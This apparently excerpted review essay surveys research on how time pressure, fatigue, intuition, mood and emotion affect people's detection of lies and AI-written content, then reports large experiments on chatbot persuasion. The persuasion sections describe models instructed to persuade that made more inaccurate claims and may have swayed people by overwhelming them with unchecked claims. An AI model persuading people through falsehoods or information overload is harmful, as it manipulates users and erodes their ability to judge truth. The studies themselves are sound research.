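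There seems to be no comparable experiment on recognising AI-written text or AI-generated voices. Some studies give every participant the same brief exposure. *When fakes feel real*, for example, shows each real or fake face for three seconds. Because the time limit doesn't vary, these studies can't show how extra time would affect accuracy.

### Readers who choose to answer quickly

For AI-written text, the evidence comes from people who set their own pace. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, analysed 2,438 judgements by 504 people on JudgeGPT, a website where visitors read pieces of news and use separate sliders to judge who wrote them and whether they are real. They split the judgements at the median time of 34 seconds:

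| Time taken | Right about origin | Right about truth |
|---|---|---|
| 34 seconds or less | 47.8% | 67.3% |
| More than 34 seconds | 56.4% | 74.1% |

Loth and colleagues call these differences exploratory. They did not run a repeated-measures test to account for many judgements coming from the same person, so a few careless visitors could explain much of the gap. The texts came from models that are now old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and including small open models from the same period.

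The origin figures have a more serious problem because about 97% of the judgements concerned AI-written text. A visitor who always answered "machine" would have scored about 97%, and slower readers may have scored higher simply because they suspected a machine more often. The paper also reports overall accuracy of 58.4% on AI text, which is higher than the accuracy of either the fast or the slow half. That is hard to explain when almost all the texts were AI-written.

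The figures for truth are easier to believe, and they are in the same direction as the results of experiments with imposed deadlines. The gap of 6.8 percentage points is about twice the gap Sultan and colleagues found with their deadline. Careless visitors would inflate an observed gap, but the larger gap could also reflect differences in the texts and the amount of time.

Other observational studies also link speed with poor performance. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people were right 53.8% of the time. Their fast answers were close to guessing, and their slower ones were more accurate. Participants with higher scores also tended to take longer over the whole session, so slower answers may be more accurate partly because more careful people gave them. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges picked the more human-looking of two texts. Judgements made in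 under 10.6 seconds split almost evenly between the two kinds of text, whereas slower readers leaned towards one kind.

### Judging many messages in a row

People who judge many messages in a row may get worse at telling true from false even without a deadline. On JudgeGPT, visitors' accuracy at identifying fake news fell from 71.2% over their first ten judgements to 60.9% over judgements 21 to 30, while their accuracy at telling whether a human or an AI wrote the item stayed at about 56%. Loth and colleagues suggest that fatigue first weakens the ability to assess content, and that a propagandist could exploit this by flooding people with material.

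The evidence for that is weak. The average participant made only about five judgements, so the figures for later judgements come from a small group of persistent visitors who may have been different from the start. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also reports a different pattern on the same website. Accuracy improved over the first 15–20 items and declined only after about 30, as people increasingly defaulted to "fake", which should *raise* the share of fake news they catch. That paper's figures are also inconsistent, since it reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people who supposedly made at least five each, which would total at least 5,270.

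*Can Humans Detect AI?* found no sign of fatigue, because the judges' choices were almost identical in the early, middle and late parts of a session. People probably tire eventually, but these studies don't show when, or which judgements get worse first.

### The case for judging lies by intuition

Some psychologists have claimed that careful thought doesn't help people catch liars and may even hinder them. Albrechtsen and colleagues (2009) argued that intuitive judgement could do better, and *Unconscious processes improve lie detection* (Reinhard and colleagues, 2013) reported five experiments supporting a similar idea. Before asking for a verdict, the researchers kept some judges from thinking consciously about what they had seen. These judges were more accurate than those encouraged to deliberate and those who decided at once.

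The reasoning is that a lie leaves many faint clues in a person's words and manner, too many to weigh consciously, and that the mind can combine them while attention is elsewhere. *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* makes a related prediction, that watching someone lie automatically brings ideas of deception to mind, even if viewers' stated judgments are little better than chance.

Even taken at face value, the five experiments don't support deciding quickly, because judges who decided at once did worse than those who had extra time but were distracted from thinking about the question.

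The finding has also been hard to replicate. In *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, Moi and Shanks (2015) had 226 people across two experiments judge eight videos either immediately, after a distraction or after deliberating. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Chris Street, who proposed the adaptive lie detector account, reviewed the wider research with Miguel Vadillo in *Can the Unconscious Boost Lie-Detection Accuracy?* (2016). They argue that the positive results do not replicate, and that studies that found an improvement do not rule out conscious thinking as the cause. Someone given a distracting task may still think about the video while doing it.

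Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical*, also argues from his own theory that if people believe by default, preventing them from thinking should make them easier to fool. He holds that disciplined, effortful thought catches more lies than intuition does. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, are less ready to dismiss unconscious detection, though they too describe the results as inconsistent.

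The critics have the stronger case, but the failed replication also counts against advice to think carefully, since people who deliberated did no better than those who decided at once. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* suggests a reason. Most people believe that liars smile more, blink more and look away, but liars and truth-tellers do not differ in these respects, so spending more time looking for these signs does not help.

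### When more time should help

More time can help only if people can use it to look for valid clues. A reader can compare a headline with what they already know or notice an odd source, and someone looking at a picture can check the hands for errors. Finding these clues takes a few seconds, so a deadline may cut the search short.

A deadline should reduce accuracy little if there are no valid clues or people rely on the wrong ones. *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* reports an experiment where participants judged from faces whether strangers would cooperate. The researchers made some participants answer quickly (3.4 seconds on average) and made others wait before answering (6.9 seconds). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Hurried participants did better on male faces but not on female ones, which may well be due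 to chance.

AI-written text is probably harder to spot than an AI-generated picture with a malformed hand, but easier than an AI-generated face with no visible flaws. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. The readers began with mistaken ideas about how rigid and how readable AI writing is, and feedback on their answers helped to correct them. This suggests that extra time helps readers who have learned the right clues more than those who trust the wrong ones. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving trained and untrained readers different deadlines.

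How people use extra time also matters. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people under time pressure relied more on automated face recognition, and readers with no time to check a message may likewise accept a ready-made verdict. Readers who do have time may check in ways that don't help. In *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, people judged news better when they could read the whole article or see information about its source. Encouraging them to search online increased belief in true stories, but also in false and misleading ones.

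## Do mood and emotion change how well people detect deception?

Mood and emotion may change how a reader examines a message, even when there is plenty of time. A mood, such as cheerfulness or sadness, is a mild, lasting feeling that isn't about anything in particular. Emotions such as anger and fear are stronger, shorter and about something specific. Most experiments on feelings and lie detection are about mood, and the best-known claim from them is that sad people are harder to fool than happy ones.

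### Are sad people better judges, or only more suspicious?

The claim comes mostly from Joseph Forgas, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, and an experiment he published with Rebekah East in 2008. They used films to put participants in a good, neutral or bad mood. The participants then watched videos of men and women denying a theft and decided whether each speaker was guilty. Half of the speakers were lying, and every speaker could earn free cinema tickets by being believed.

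In *Can Sadness Be Good for You?*, Forgas (2014) reports that sadness made judges say "guilty" more often and, according to a signal detection analysis, also made them better at telling liars from honest people. His later review, *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, adds that only the sad judges did better than chance. Neither review gives the d′ values or the number of judges, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

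A sad judge could catch more liars through suspicion alone, like Ben in the earlier example. Take three more imaginary judges, who each see equal numbers of liars and honest people:

| Judge | Liars called guilty | Honest people called guilty | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, in a neutral mood | 50% | 45% | 0.13 | +0.06 |
| Eve, sad and more suspicious | 60% | 55% | 0.13 | −0.19 |
| Finn, sad, more suspicious and more sensitive | 65% | 50% | 0.39 | −0.19 |

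Eve and Finn both say "guilty" 57.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for Dan, but only Finn has become better at telling lies from truth. Forgas claims that sad judges resemble Finn. If 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, Finn catches seven or eight more lies than Dan but also rejects nearly 50 more honest messages.

Extra suspicion alone makes people better at judging lies and worse at judging truths, so one way to tell Eve's pattern from Finn's is to score honest and dishonest messages separately. Reinhard and Schwarz (2012) did this in two experiments in *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection*. People in a bad mood judged both truths and lies more accurately than people in a good mood, which suspicion can't explain.

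In their third experiment, the researchers tested what the judges paid attention to by varying how plausible the message was and whether the speaker fidgeted or stayed calm. Only plausibility influenced the sad judges, and only the speaker's movements influenced the happy ones. This would explain the difference in accuracy, because what people say is usually a better clue to lying than how they move.

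A 2011 interview experiment with 208 participants is closer to a conversation with a chatbot, because the interviewers could ask questions. Interviewers in a happy mood were less likely to detect deception than those in a sad mood, whether they were talking to a friend or a stranger. The experiment compared happy people only with sad people, so we can't tell whether happiness hurt detection or sadness helped it. The happy interviewers may also have been more trusting rather than less skilled at detecting deception.

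### Why mood might matter

Reinhard and Schwarz's experiments build on feelings-as-information theory, which Norbert Schwarz developed with Gerald Clore. People often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it, and they can mistake a feeling they already had for a reaction to it. Someone who is gloomy because of the weather may feel uneasy while reading an email from a new supplier and blame the email for the unease.

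According to the theory, mood also carries information about the situation as a whole. A bad mood signals that something is wrong, so people think carefully about the content of a message. A good mood signals that all is well, so they can go by whatever is most noticeable, such as a speaker's fidgeting.

Forgas prefers an account by Herbert Bless and Klaus Fiedler, in which mood changes how people think more than how much effort they make. In this account, sad people use accommodative processing, building a judgement from the details in front of them, while happy people use assimilative processing, fitting what they see into what they already know and believe. Forgas adds that a sad mood brings unfavourable thoughts and memories to mind, which makes other people look less trustworthy. He therefore predicts that sad people will be both more suspicious and better at telling lies from truth.

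The two accounts differ more in their explanations than in their predictions, and they agree about messages that contain no useful clue. Close attention can't improve sensitivity to such messages, so d′ should not change. Suspicion should still rise, because a sad reader can mistake a leftover mood for distrust or think of more reasons for distrust. The likely result is Eve's pattern. If the most striking details are misleading, a sad reader who studies them closely may do worse.

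In some of Forgas's other experiments, participants had no useful clue on which to base their judgments. He and East showed people photographs of professional actors with happy, neutral or unhappy expressions and asked how genuine the expressions were. People in a good mood rated all three kinds as more genuine than people in a bad mood did. In another experiment, Forgas and colleagues asked people how meaningful and profound they found random combinations of New Age or psychological jargon, such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity". Happy participants saw more meaning in them than neutral or sad participants did.

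These results concern trust rather than skill at detecting deception, because a reader could correctly rate all the nonsense as meaningless by dismissing everything. In the jargon experiment, the happy group differed from both the neutral and sad groups, which suggests that good moods may increase gullibility more than bad moods reduce it.

Sad people also did better in experiments where a useful clue was available. In one experiment, participants rated 25 true and 25 false trivia statements and learned which were true. Two weeks later, Forgas put them in a good or bad mood and asked them about the statements again. Only the sad participants could still tell true from false, while the happy ones tended to rate any statement they had seen before as true. All of them had learned the answers earlier, so the sad participants could draw on more than a vague sense of familiarity.

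Forgas found a similar result for false details hidden in questions. Participants saw photographs of a car crash that showed a yield sign but no stop sign, then answered questions such as whether they had noticed the stop sign. Such questions can plant a false memory, but they had almost no effect on people who were sad when they read them. In a related experiment, happy participants who were told to control their feelings were still misled.

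If sadness does improve lie detection, it probably does so by directing attention to the speaker's words, as Reinhard and Schwarz concluded, rather than to the speaker's face. Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues (2020) point out in *Veracity judgement, not accuracy* that behavioural signs of lying are scarce, unreliable and rarely specific to lies. In their first experiment, with 41 people, those who were better at reading brief facial expressions were no better at catching lies, and more empathetic people were worse. In the second, training people to recognise emotions in faces made no difference.

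Time pressure could weaken this benefit. In Forgas's experiments, people in a bad mood took longer to read about others and judge them, so part of their advantage may come from the extra time. Fiedler argues that people are most likely to mistake a mood for a reaction to what they are judging when time or attention is short. On that reasoning, a sad reader with a deadline might read less carefully but stay suspicious. The mood experiments described so far did not set deadlines, so this remains a prediction.

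### Anger and sadness

Most of this work treats "negative mood" as one thing and produces it with sad films or memories, but anger, which is just as unpleasant as sadness, may have the opposite effect. In a 1985 classification of emotions, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth associated anger, disgust, happiness and contentment with feeling certain, and sadness, fear, worry, hope and surprise with feeling uncertain. Someone who already feels certain has little reason to examine a message closely. If certainty matters more than pleasantness, angry people should judge lies more like happy people than like sad ones.

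In *Effects of Anger and Sadness on Detecting Deception*, Park and Daibo (2014) tested this with 47 students at a Japanese university. Each student spent ten minutes writing about a recent event that had made them very angry, one that had made them very sad, or what they had done that morning. They then watched four interviews, each a little over a minute long, in which other students described a theft they had seen on film. Two of the speakers were honest, and the other two lied because the researchers had asked them to protect the thieves as if the thieves were their friends.

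A second paper, published in Korean, reports the same procedure with the same four videos and 49 students. In it, Park (2015), in *판단자의 부정적 감정과 거짓말 판단과의 관계에서 확실성의 매개효과 검증*, examined whether certainty explains the effect of emotion on lie detection. The two papers report very similar accuracy:

| Group | Park and Daibo | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| Neutral | 46.8% | 46.9% |
| Angry | 38.3% | 35.9% |

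Each student judged only four videos, so these large percentage differences reflect small differences in the number of correct judgments. In the later paper, sad students judged about 2.7 videos correctly on average, and angry students about 1.4. In both papers, sad students did significantly better than angry ones, but angry students did not do significantly worse than neutral ones, so the results don't establish that anger makes people easier to fool.

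Emotion had much the same effect on how accurately people judged honest and dishonest speakers, which is evidence that it made them better at telling the two apart rather than more suspicious. This evidence is weak because the experiments used two videos of each kind and about 16 students in each group, so they could easily have missed a sizeable shift in suspicion.

The papers give different reasons for the gap. Park and Daibo asked the students whether they had relied more on the speaker's words or on nonverbal behaviour. Sad students relied more on the words, which accounted for part of their advantage over angry students. Park had students rate how sure they were of their verdicts on a six-point scale. Angry students averaged 3.73 and sad students 2.94. Once the analysis controlled for certainty, the remaining effect of emotion was no longer significant.

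The data do not fully support Park's conclusion that certainty explains the whole effect. Adjusting for certainty reduced the standardised effect of emotion on accuracy from 0.55 to 0.21. More than a third of the effect remained, and a sample of 33 angry and sad students is too small to dismiss it. Park also measured certainty but did not manipulate it. Students who found the videos confusing might have been less certain and more careful for reasons unrelated to sadness, and Park acknowledges that a follow-up should vary certainty directly.

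The two papers should probably count as one result because their participants appear to overlap. Their neutral groups have the same numbers of men and women as each other, and nearly identical accuracy and ratings of anger and sadness. The averages for the other two groups are consistent with adding one person to each of the earlier groups. The overlap is an inference from these figures, since Park describes the Korean paper as a revision of part of a doctoral thesis with an additional experiment. If the participants do overlap, the result is also fragile, because the difference between sad and neutral students fell just short of significance in the earlier paper and reached it in the later one.

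Earlier research on anger is inconsistent too. Park and Daibo cite an experiment by Galen Bodenhausen and colleagues in which people judged someone accused of an offence. Angry people were more likely to see the accused as guilty if he fitted a stereotype, whereas sad people were not. But Forgas reports an opposite result from a computer game in which players had to shoot only at people carrying guns. Players were generally more inclined to shoot at people in Muslim headdress, and angry players showed this bias less than happy ones. The tasks were very different, and split-second decisions to shoot may not be a good guide to how people judge a statement. Still, the results make it hard to say that anger always leads people to rely on shortcuts.

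### Relying on emotion when judging news

Researchers studying fake news have tested more broadly whether being emotional at all makes people more likely to believe false claims. In the first study in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), 409 people described their current emotions and then judged real and fake headlines laid out as Facebook posts. People who reported stronger emotions believed more of the fake headlines, but not more of the real ones. This held for a wide range of pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

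Because that is only a correlation, Martel and colleagues ran four more experiments, with 3,884 people in total according to *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news*, a review of the field. They encouraged some participants to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason, and gave a third group no encouragement either way. Relying on emotion increased belief in fake news and made people worse at telling it from real news, whether or not the headline suited their politics.

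Bago and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave readers a deadline and a memory task, which increased belief in false headlines but not in true ones. Both results fit the fast-and-slow account. The emotion result is also the best-supported finding about emotion and false messages, because it comes from far more participants than the mood experiments on lie detection.

If any strong emotion goes with greater belief in fake news, sad readers should be more gullible than calm ones, which doesn't fit easily with the claim that sadness protects people. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a 2023 survey of the research, obscures this conflict by crediting Martel and colleagues with the view that happiness goes with believing false information and sadness with doubting it. That view is closer to Forgas's position than to the results of Martel and colleagues' first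 study, in which the kind of emotion made little difference.

The two findings may both be right, because people can feel sad without relying on that feeling to make judgments. A sad reader may still examine a headline carefully, and Reinhard and Schwarz's sad judges apparently did something similar. Martel and colleagues' experiments changed how people approached the headlines rather than how they felt. Telling sad people to trust their feelings would be a useful test, since feelings-as-information theory suggests that they should become more suspicious of both true and false headlines.

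The strength of an emotion may also matter. Forgas studied mild moods, and Park and Daibo warn that severe depression or anxiety can stop people from thinking effectively. A slightly sad reader might check a message more carefully, while a distraught reader might be unable to check it at all.

Surveys of fraud victims are consistent with this but can't show that emotion made them vulnerable. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that questioned 3,280 adults in detail for AARP, an American organisation for older people. The 1,085 who had lost money to a scam reported more stressful life events than the others (an average of 4.0, compared with 1.9) and stronger emotional arousal. They had also encountered 58% more fraud attempts, which would raise their chances of losing money whatever their mood. Losing money is also stressful in itself and may affect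 how people remember the encounter.

An emotional message can also affect its reader's judgement regardless of the reader's prior mood. In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, older adults were more inclined than young adults to believe emotional pleas. Those who showed this truth bias gave more money to murderers who were lying, but older adults as a group still gave the murderers about as much as young adults did, around $31. The study compared people of different ages at one time and did not vary how emotional they felt.

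### How solid is the evidence on mood?

Much of the evidence that sadness makes people less gullible comes from one laboratory, led by Forgas. He reviews his experiments again in *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics?*, which covers truth judgements, misleading information, lie detection and the tendency to see meaning in nonsense. In all four areas, good moods increased gullibility and bad moods reduced it. The effect may be strong and general, but the results could also be this consistent because experiments that didn't work went unpublished, and Forgas's reviews of his own successful experiments can't rule this out.

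Other researchers' results mostly point the same way, which supports the theory. But Reinhard and Schwarz, the interview experiment, and Park and Daibo all used different tasks from Forgas and East's. Their experiments test the same general idea, but the original still needs to be repeated with a large sample and a plan fixed in advance. One reason for caution is that Moi and Shanks failed to replicate the result of five experiments on unconscious lie detection that Reinhard also led.

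The number of speakers matters as much as the number of judges. Some people seem honest whether or not they are lying, and a few liars give themselves away to almost everybody. Park and Daibo used only two liars and two honest speakers, so their results could depend on the manner of those four students, and recruiting more judges would not solve this. A better experiment would show each judge a random selection from dozens of speakers.

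The judges' moods are also somewhat uncertain. The students in Park and Daibo's angry group rated their anger at 4.0 out of 6 on average, but they rated their sadness at 3.2, so they were not simply angry. They gave these ratings after judging the videos, because asking earlier can draw attention to a mood and weaken its influence. By then, the judging task might have changed how they felt.

Ten minutes of writing or a sad film also doesn't reproduce the mood of a bad week. Forgas has tried to study natural moods by asking customers leaving a small shop which trinkets they had seen near the till. Customers remembered more on cold, rainy days with gloomy music playing than on bright days with cheerful music. The result suggests that everyday moods affect attention to detail. However, different people may go shopping in the rain, and the study tested memory for objects rather than the ability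 to detect lies.

Park and Daibo describe another theory, proposed by Hunsinger, Isbell and Clore (2012), that mood has no fixed link with a style of thinking. A good mood encourages people to continue with whatever style is dominant at the time, and a bad mood discourages it. Sadness might then make somebody who is idly scrolling through news skim less. But a fraud investigator is supposed to think carefully from the start, so sadness could make the investigator less careful.

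### Mood and AI-written text

None of these experiments used messages written by a language model. The mood studies used human speakers, photographs, trivia and nonsense, and Martel and colleagues took their fake headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes. The New Age jargon comes closest, because a spoof website generated it by combining words at random. But a chatbot's false answers usually make sense, so detecting them is a very different test.

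One proposed cause of the mood effect is that happy people are distracted by cues such as fidgeting. A chatbot's written messages don't have these cues, so the gap between happy and sad readers might be smaller than it was for video. But happy readers could rely on other surface features instead, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout.

Sad readers relied on plausibility, which helps when liars tell implausible stories, but language models are good at making false claims plausible. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, false explanations were more convincing when they logically supported the verdict. Someone who reads such an explanation closely without knowing the facts may find it more persuasive than someone who skims it. Sadness should therefore help most with messages that contain an inconsistency or a claim the reader can check against what they know.

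People tend to judge a statement true more often when it is easy to process. An experiment by Forgas and Alex Koch suggests that mood might also matter by changing this tendency. They presented 30 obscure statements, half of them true, in print that was either easy or harder to see against the background. Participants in good and neutral moods believed the easy-to-see statements more. Those in a bad mood did not, and in one of his accounts Forgas says the effect reversed for them.

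AI-written text is often easy to read, so happy readers might trust it more than they should. But the experiment varied the contrast of the print, not the quality of the prose, and clear writing may not have the same effect. Ignoring how easy a text is to read also doesn't help readers identify which statements are true. A sad reader who discounts good writing will believe fewer well-written statements, whether true or false, unless the content provides a better way to judge them.

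## How far can AI persuade people, and do haste, distraction and mood weaken resistance?

A campaign message or sales pitch succeeds when it changes what people think or do, whether or not they can tell which of its claims are true. The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that a conversation of about ten minutes can move people's political views by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. Psychologists studied decades ago whether distracted, hurried or cheerful people are easier to persuade, but they used messages written by humans.

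### What a conversation adds to a message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than its message did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that a message moved people about 7 points and a conversation about 10.

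A nine-minute conversation also contains far more text than a 200-word message, so the gain may come from the extra material rather than the exchange. Two smaller studies found little benefit from conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and school policy, and the conversations were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 Hebrew speakers changed their opinions by about the same amount whether they read paragraphs or chatted on Telegram, and whether a person or an AI made the arguments. But a difference of three points could easily go undetected in a sample of 200.

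Hackenburg and colleagues also varied how the models argued. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values moved people less than either. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given the public concern about personalised propaganda.

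The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing claims runs short of true ones.

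In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek, Rand and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. According to Science News, brief chats moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less, even shortly before the 2024 election between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. In the American experiment, likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards Harris, and likely Harris voters moved about 1.5 points towards Trump. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Americans had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump, which would leave a chatbot less to add.

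Even 4 points is a lot by the standards of political advertising. Petrova (2025) notes in *AI can change political opinions* that the chatbots often outperformed television advertisements, and Rand told Scientific American that the results contradict the common view that political opinions are extremely hard to change. But a voter can ignore an advertisement more easily than a participant can ignore a conversation they are paid to have. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), a warning that voters outside an experiment might not get.

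The models were more accurate for some sides than for others, even when the researchers told them to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) worry that such persuasion can exploit gaps in a model's knowledge and so spread errors unevenly.

### AI against human persuaders

Early comparisons suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was negligible, at 0.02 standard deviations.

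This average combines very different experiments. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven came from tests of a single message rather than a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues found that the AI model, the format and the topic together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but no factor was statistically significant on its own. With only twelve estimates, several factors together will often appear to explain much of the variation, so this analysis can't show which of them made AI more persuasive.

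One of the seven studies was an early version of Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. The researchers paid people to talk quiz-takers into particular answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more successful at it. When the AI argued for wrong answers, the quiz-takers' scores fell.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the human persuaders a much better chance. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were mostly recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the political experiments, the researchers instructed them to provide information, because that had worked best in 2025. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

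The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters and professional canvassers. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited about the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, received about eight hours' pay for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, where the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

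| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders moved people about 13 points, and no individual human matched them. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

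For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They came back writing 19% longer messages with 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. (The lead of 4.1 points compares them with the AI in the same experiment. On that basis the AI had led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points, rather than 4.6.)

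The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted version did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

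In another experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from donors giving more.

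Donating part of £1 is a low-stakes decision, but it involves real money and is better evidence of influence than a rating, since earlier work on petitions found that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. The human persuaders were strangers typing in a chat window, and they could not paste in prepared text. An experienced salesperson, a friend the listener trusts, or a canvasser at the door might do better against the AI.

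### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained at least a month later. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), used the much older GPT-3.5 to persuade people about legal kidney markets and free trade, and most of the changes in opinion remained after a week.

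Most of the persuasive effect eventually fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from the later experiments about the same issues again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a follow-up to the donation experiment about four and a half months later, people received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

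A campaign would therefore gain little from reaching a voter once, months before an election. A chatbot that someone uses every day could repeat its arguments before the effect faded, but these experiments didn't test repeated persuasion on the same issue.

### Does volume inform people or overwhelm them?

An AI that makes 37 checkable claims in a conversation might persuade people because they learn something, which is honest persuasion if the claims are true. It might also persuade them because they don't have time to examine them all, which is closer to manipulation because it overloads their reasoning.

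The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford argues for the first explanation in *Language models are persuasive*. He points out that the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' American experiment used politeness and evidence more than any other strategies. People who change their minds when they hear new evidence are doing what they should. Participants in the 2026 experiments also said that they learned more from the full-speed AI than from the slower version, and that its arguments were stronger. These two ratings were about 12 points out of 100 lower for the slower version, roughly twice the drop in ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood.

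Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants apparently could barely tell which claims were false.

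The pace would have made it difficult to check claims. At 294 words each, six or seven replies come to about 1,900 words, which an adult reading 240 words a minute needs about eight minutes to read. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes, leaving about six for typing replies and thinking about the claims. Looking up even a few of them would have taken longer, and the platform ended any conversation in which one side was inactive for four minutes.

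The slowed-down AI doesn't show which explanation is right, because the constraint changed several things at once. It cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12, so participants had less to learn. It also made them wait a minute and a half for each reply, or nearly ten minutes over a whole conversation, which they could spend thinking of objections. Both explanations therefore predict that the slower AI will be less persuasive. Testing an AI that sent its usual long replies but paused between them would help separate the two, since participants would get all the information and have time to examine it.

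If AI persuades by overwhelming people, its effect should fade sooner, because opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster than opinions they have reasoned through. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans only 5%, which doesn't fit that prediction. But these percentages are very imprecise. Given the margins of error, the AI could have kept about 3% to 26% of its effect, and the humans 0% to 26%.

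Readers could also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a good case without weighing any of them. In a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students read three or nine arguments for a new university exam. Students who would not have to take the exam agreed more after reading nine arguments than after three, even if the arguments were poor. For students who would have to take it, reading nine arguments instead of three increased agreement if the arguments were good but reduced it if they were poor. If long AI replies work the same way, they should be most effective on issues that readers don't care much about.

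### Why distraction can help or harm

Resistance to persuasion depends partly on thinking of objections, which takes attention. Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested this in 1976 by having students listen to a message while recording where an X flashed on a screen. The more often the X appeared, the less attention the students had left for the message. Some students heard strong arguments, which people tend to support when they think them over, and others heard weak arguments, which are easy to object to.

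Distraction made the weak arguments more persuasive and the strong arguments less persuasive. Judging by the thoughts the students listed, this may be because distracted students came up with fewer objections to the weak message and fewer points in favour of the strong one.

A simple model with invented numbers shows the pattern. Suppose a message moves people 9 points through its tone and length alone. Thinking it over adds up to 7 points if the arguments are strong and takes away up to 7 if they are weak. If t is the share of their usual thinking that readers manage to do, then:

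shift for a strong message = 9 + 7t

shift for a weak message = 9 − 7t

| Reader | t | Strong message | Weak message | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1 | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| Partly distracted | 0.5 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Fully distracted | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

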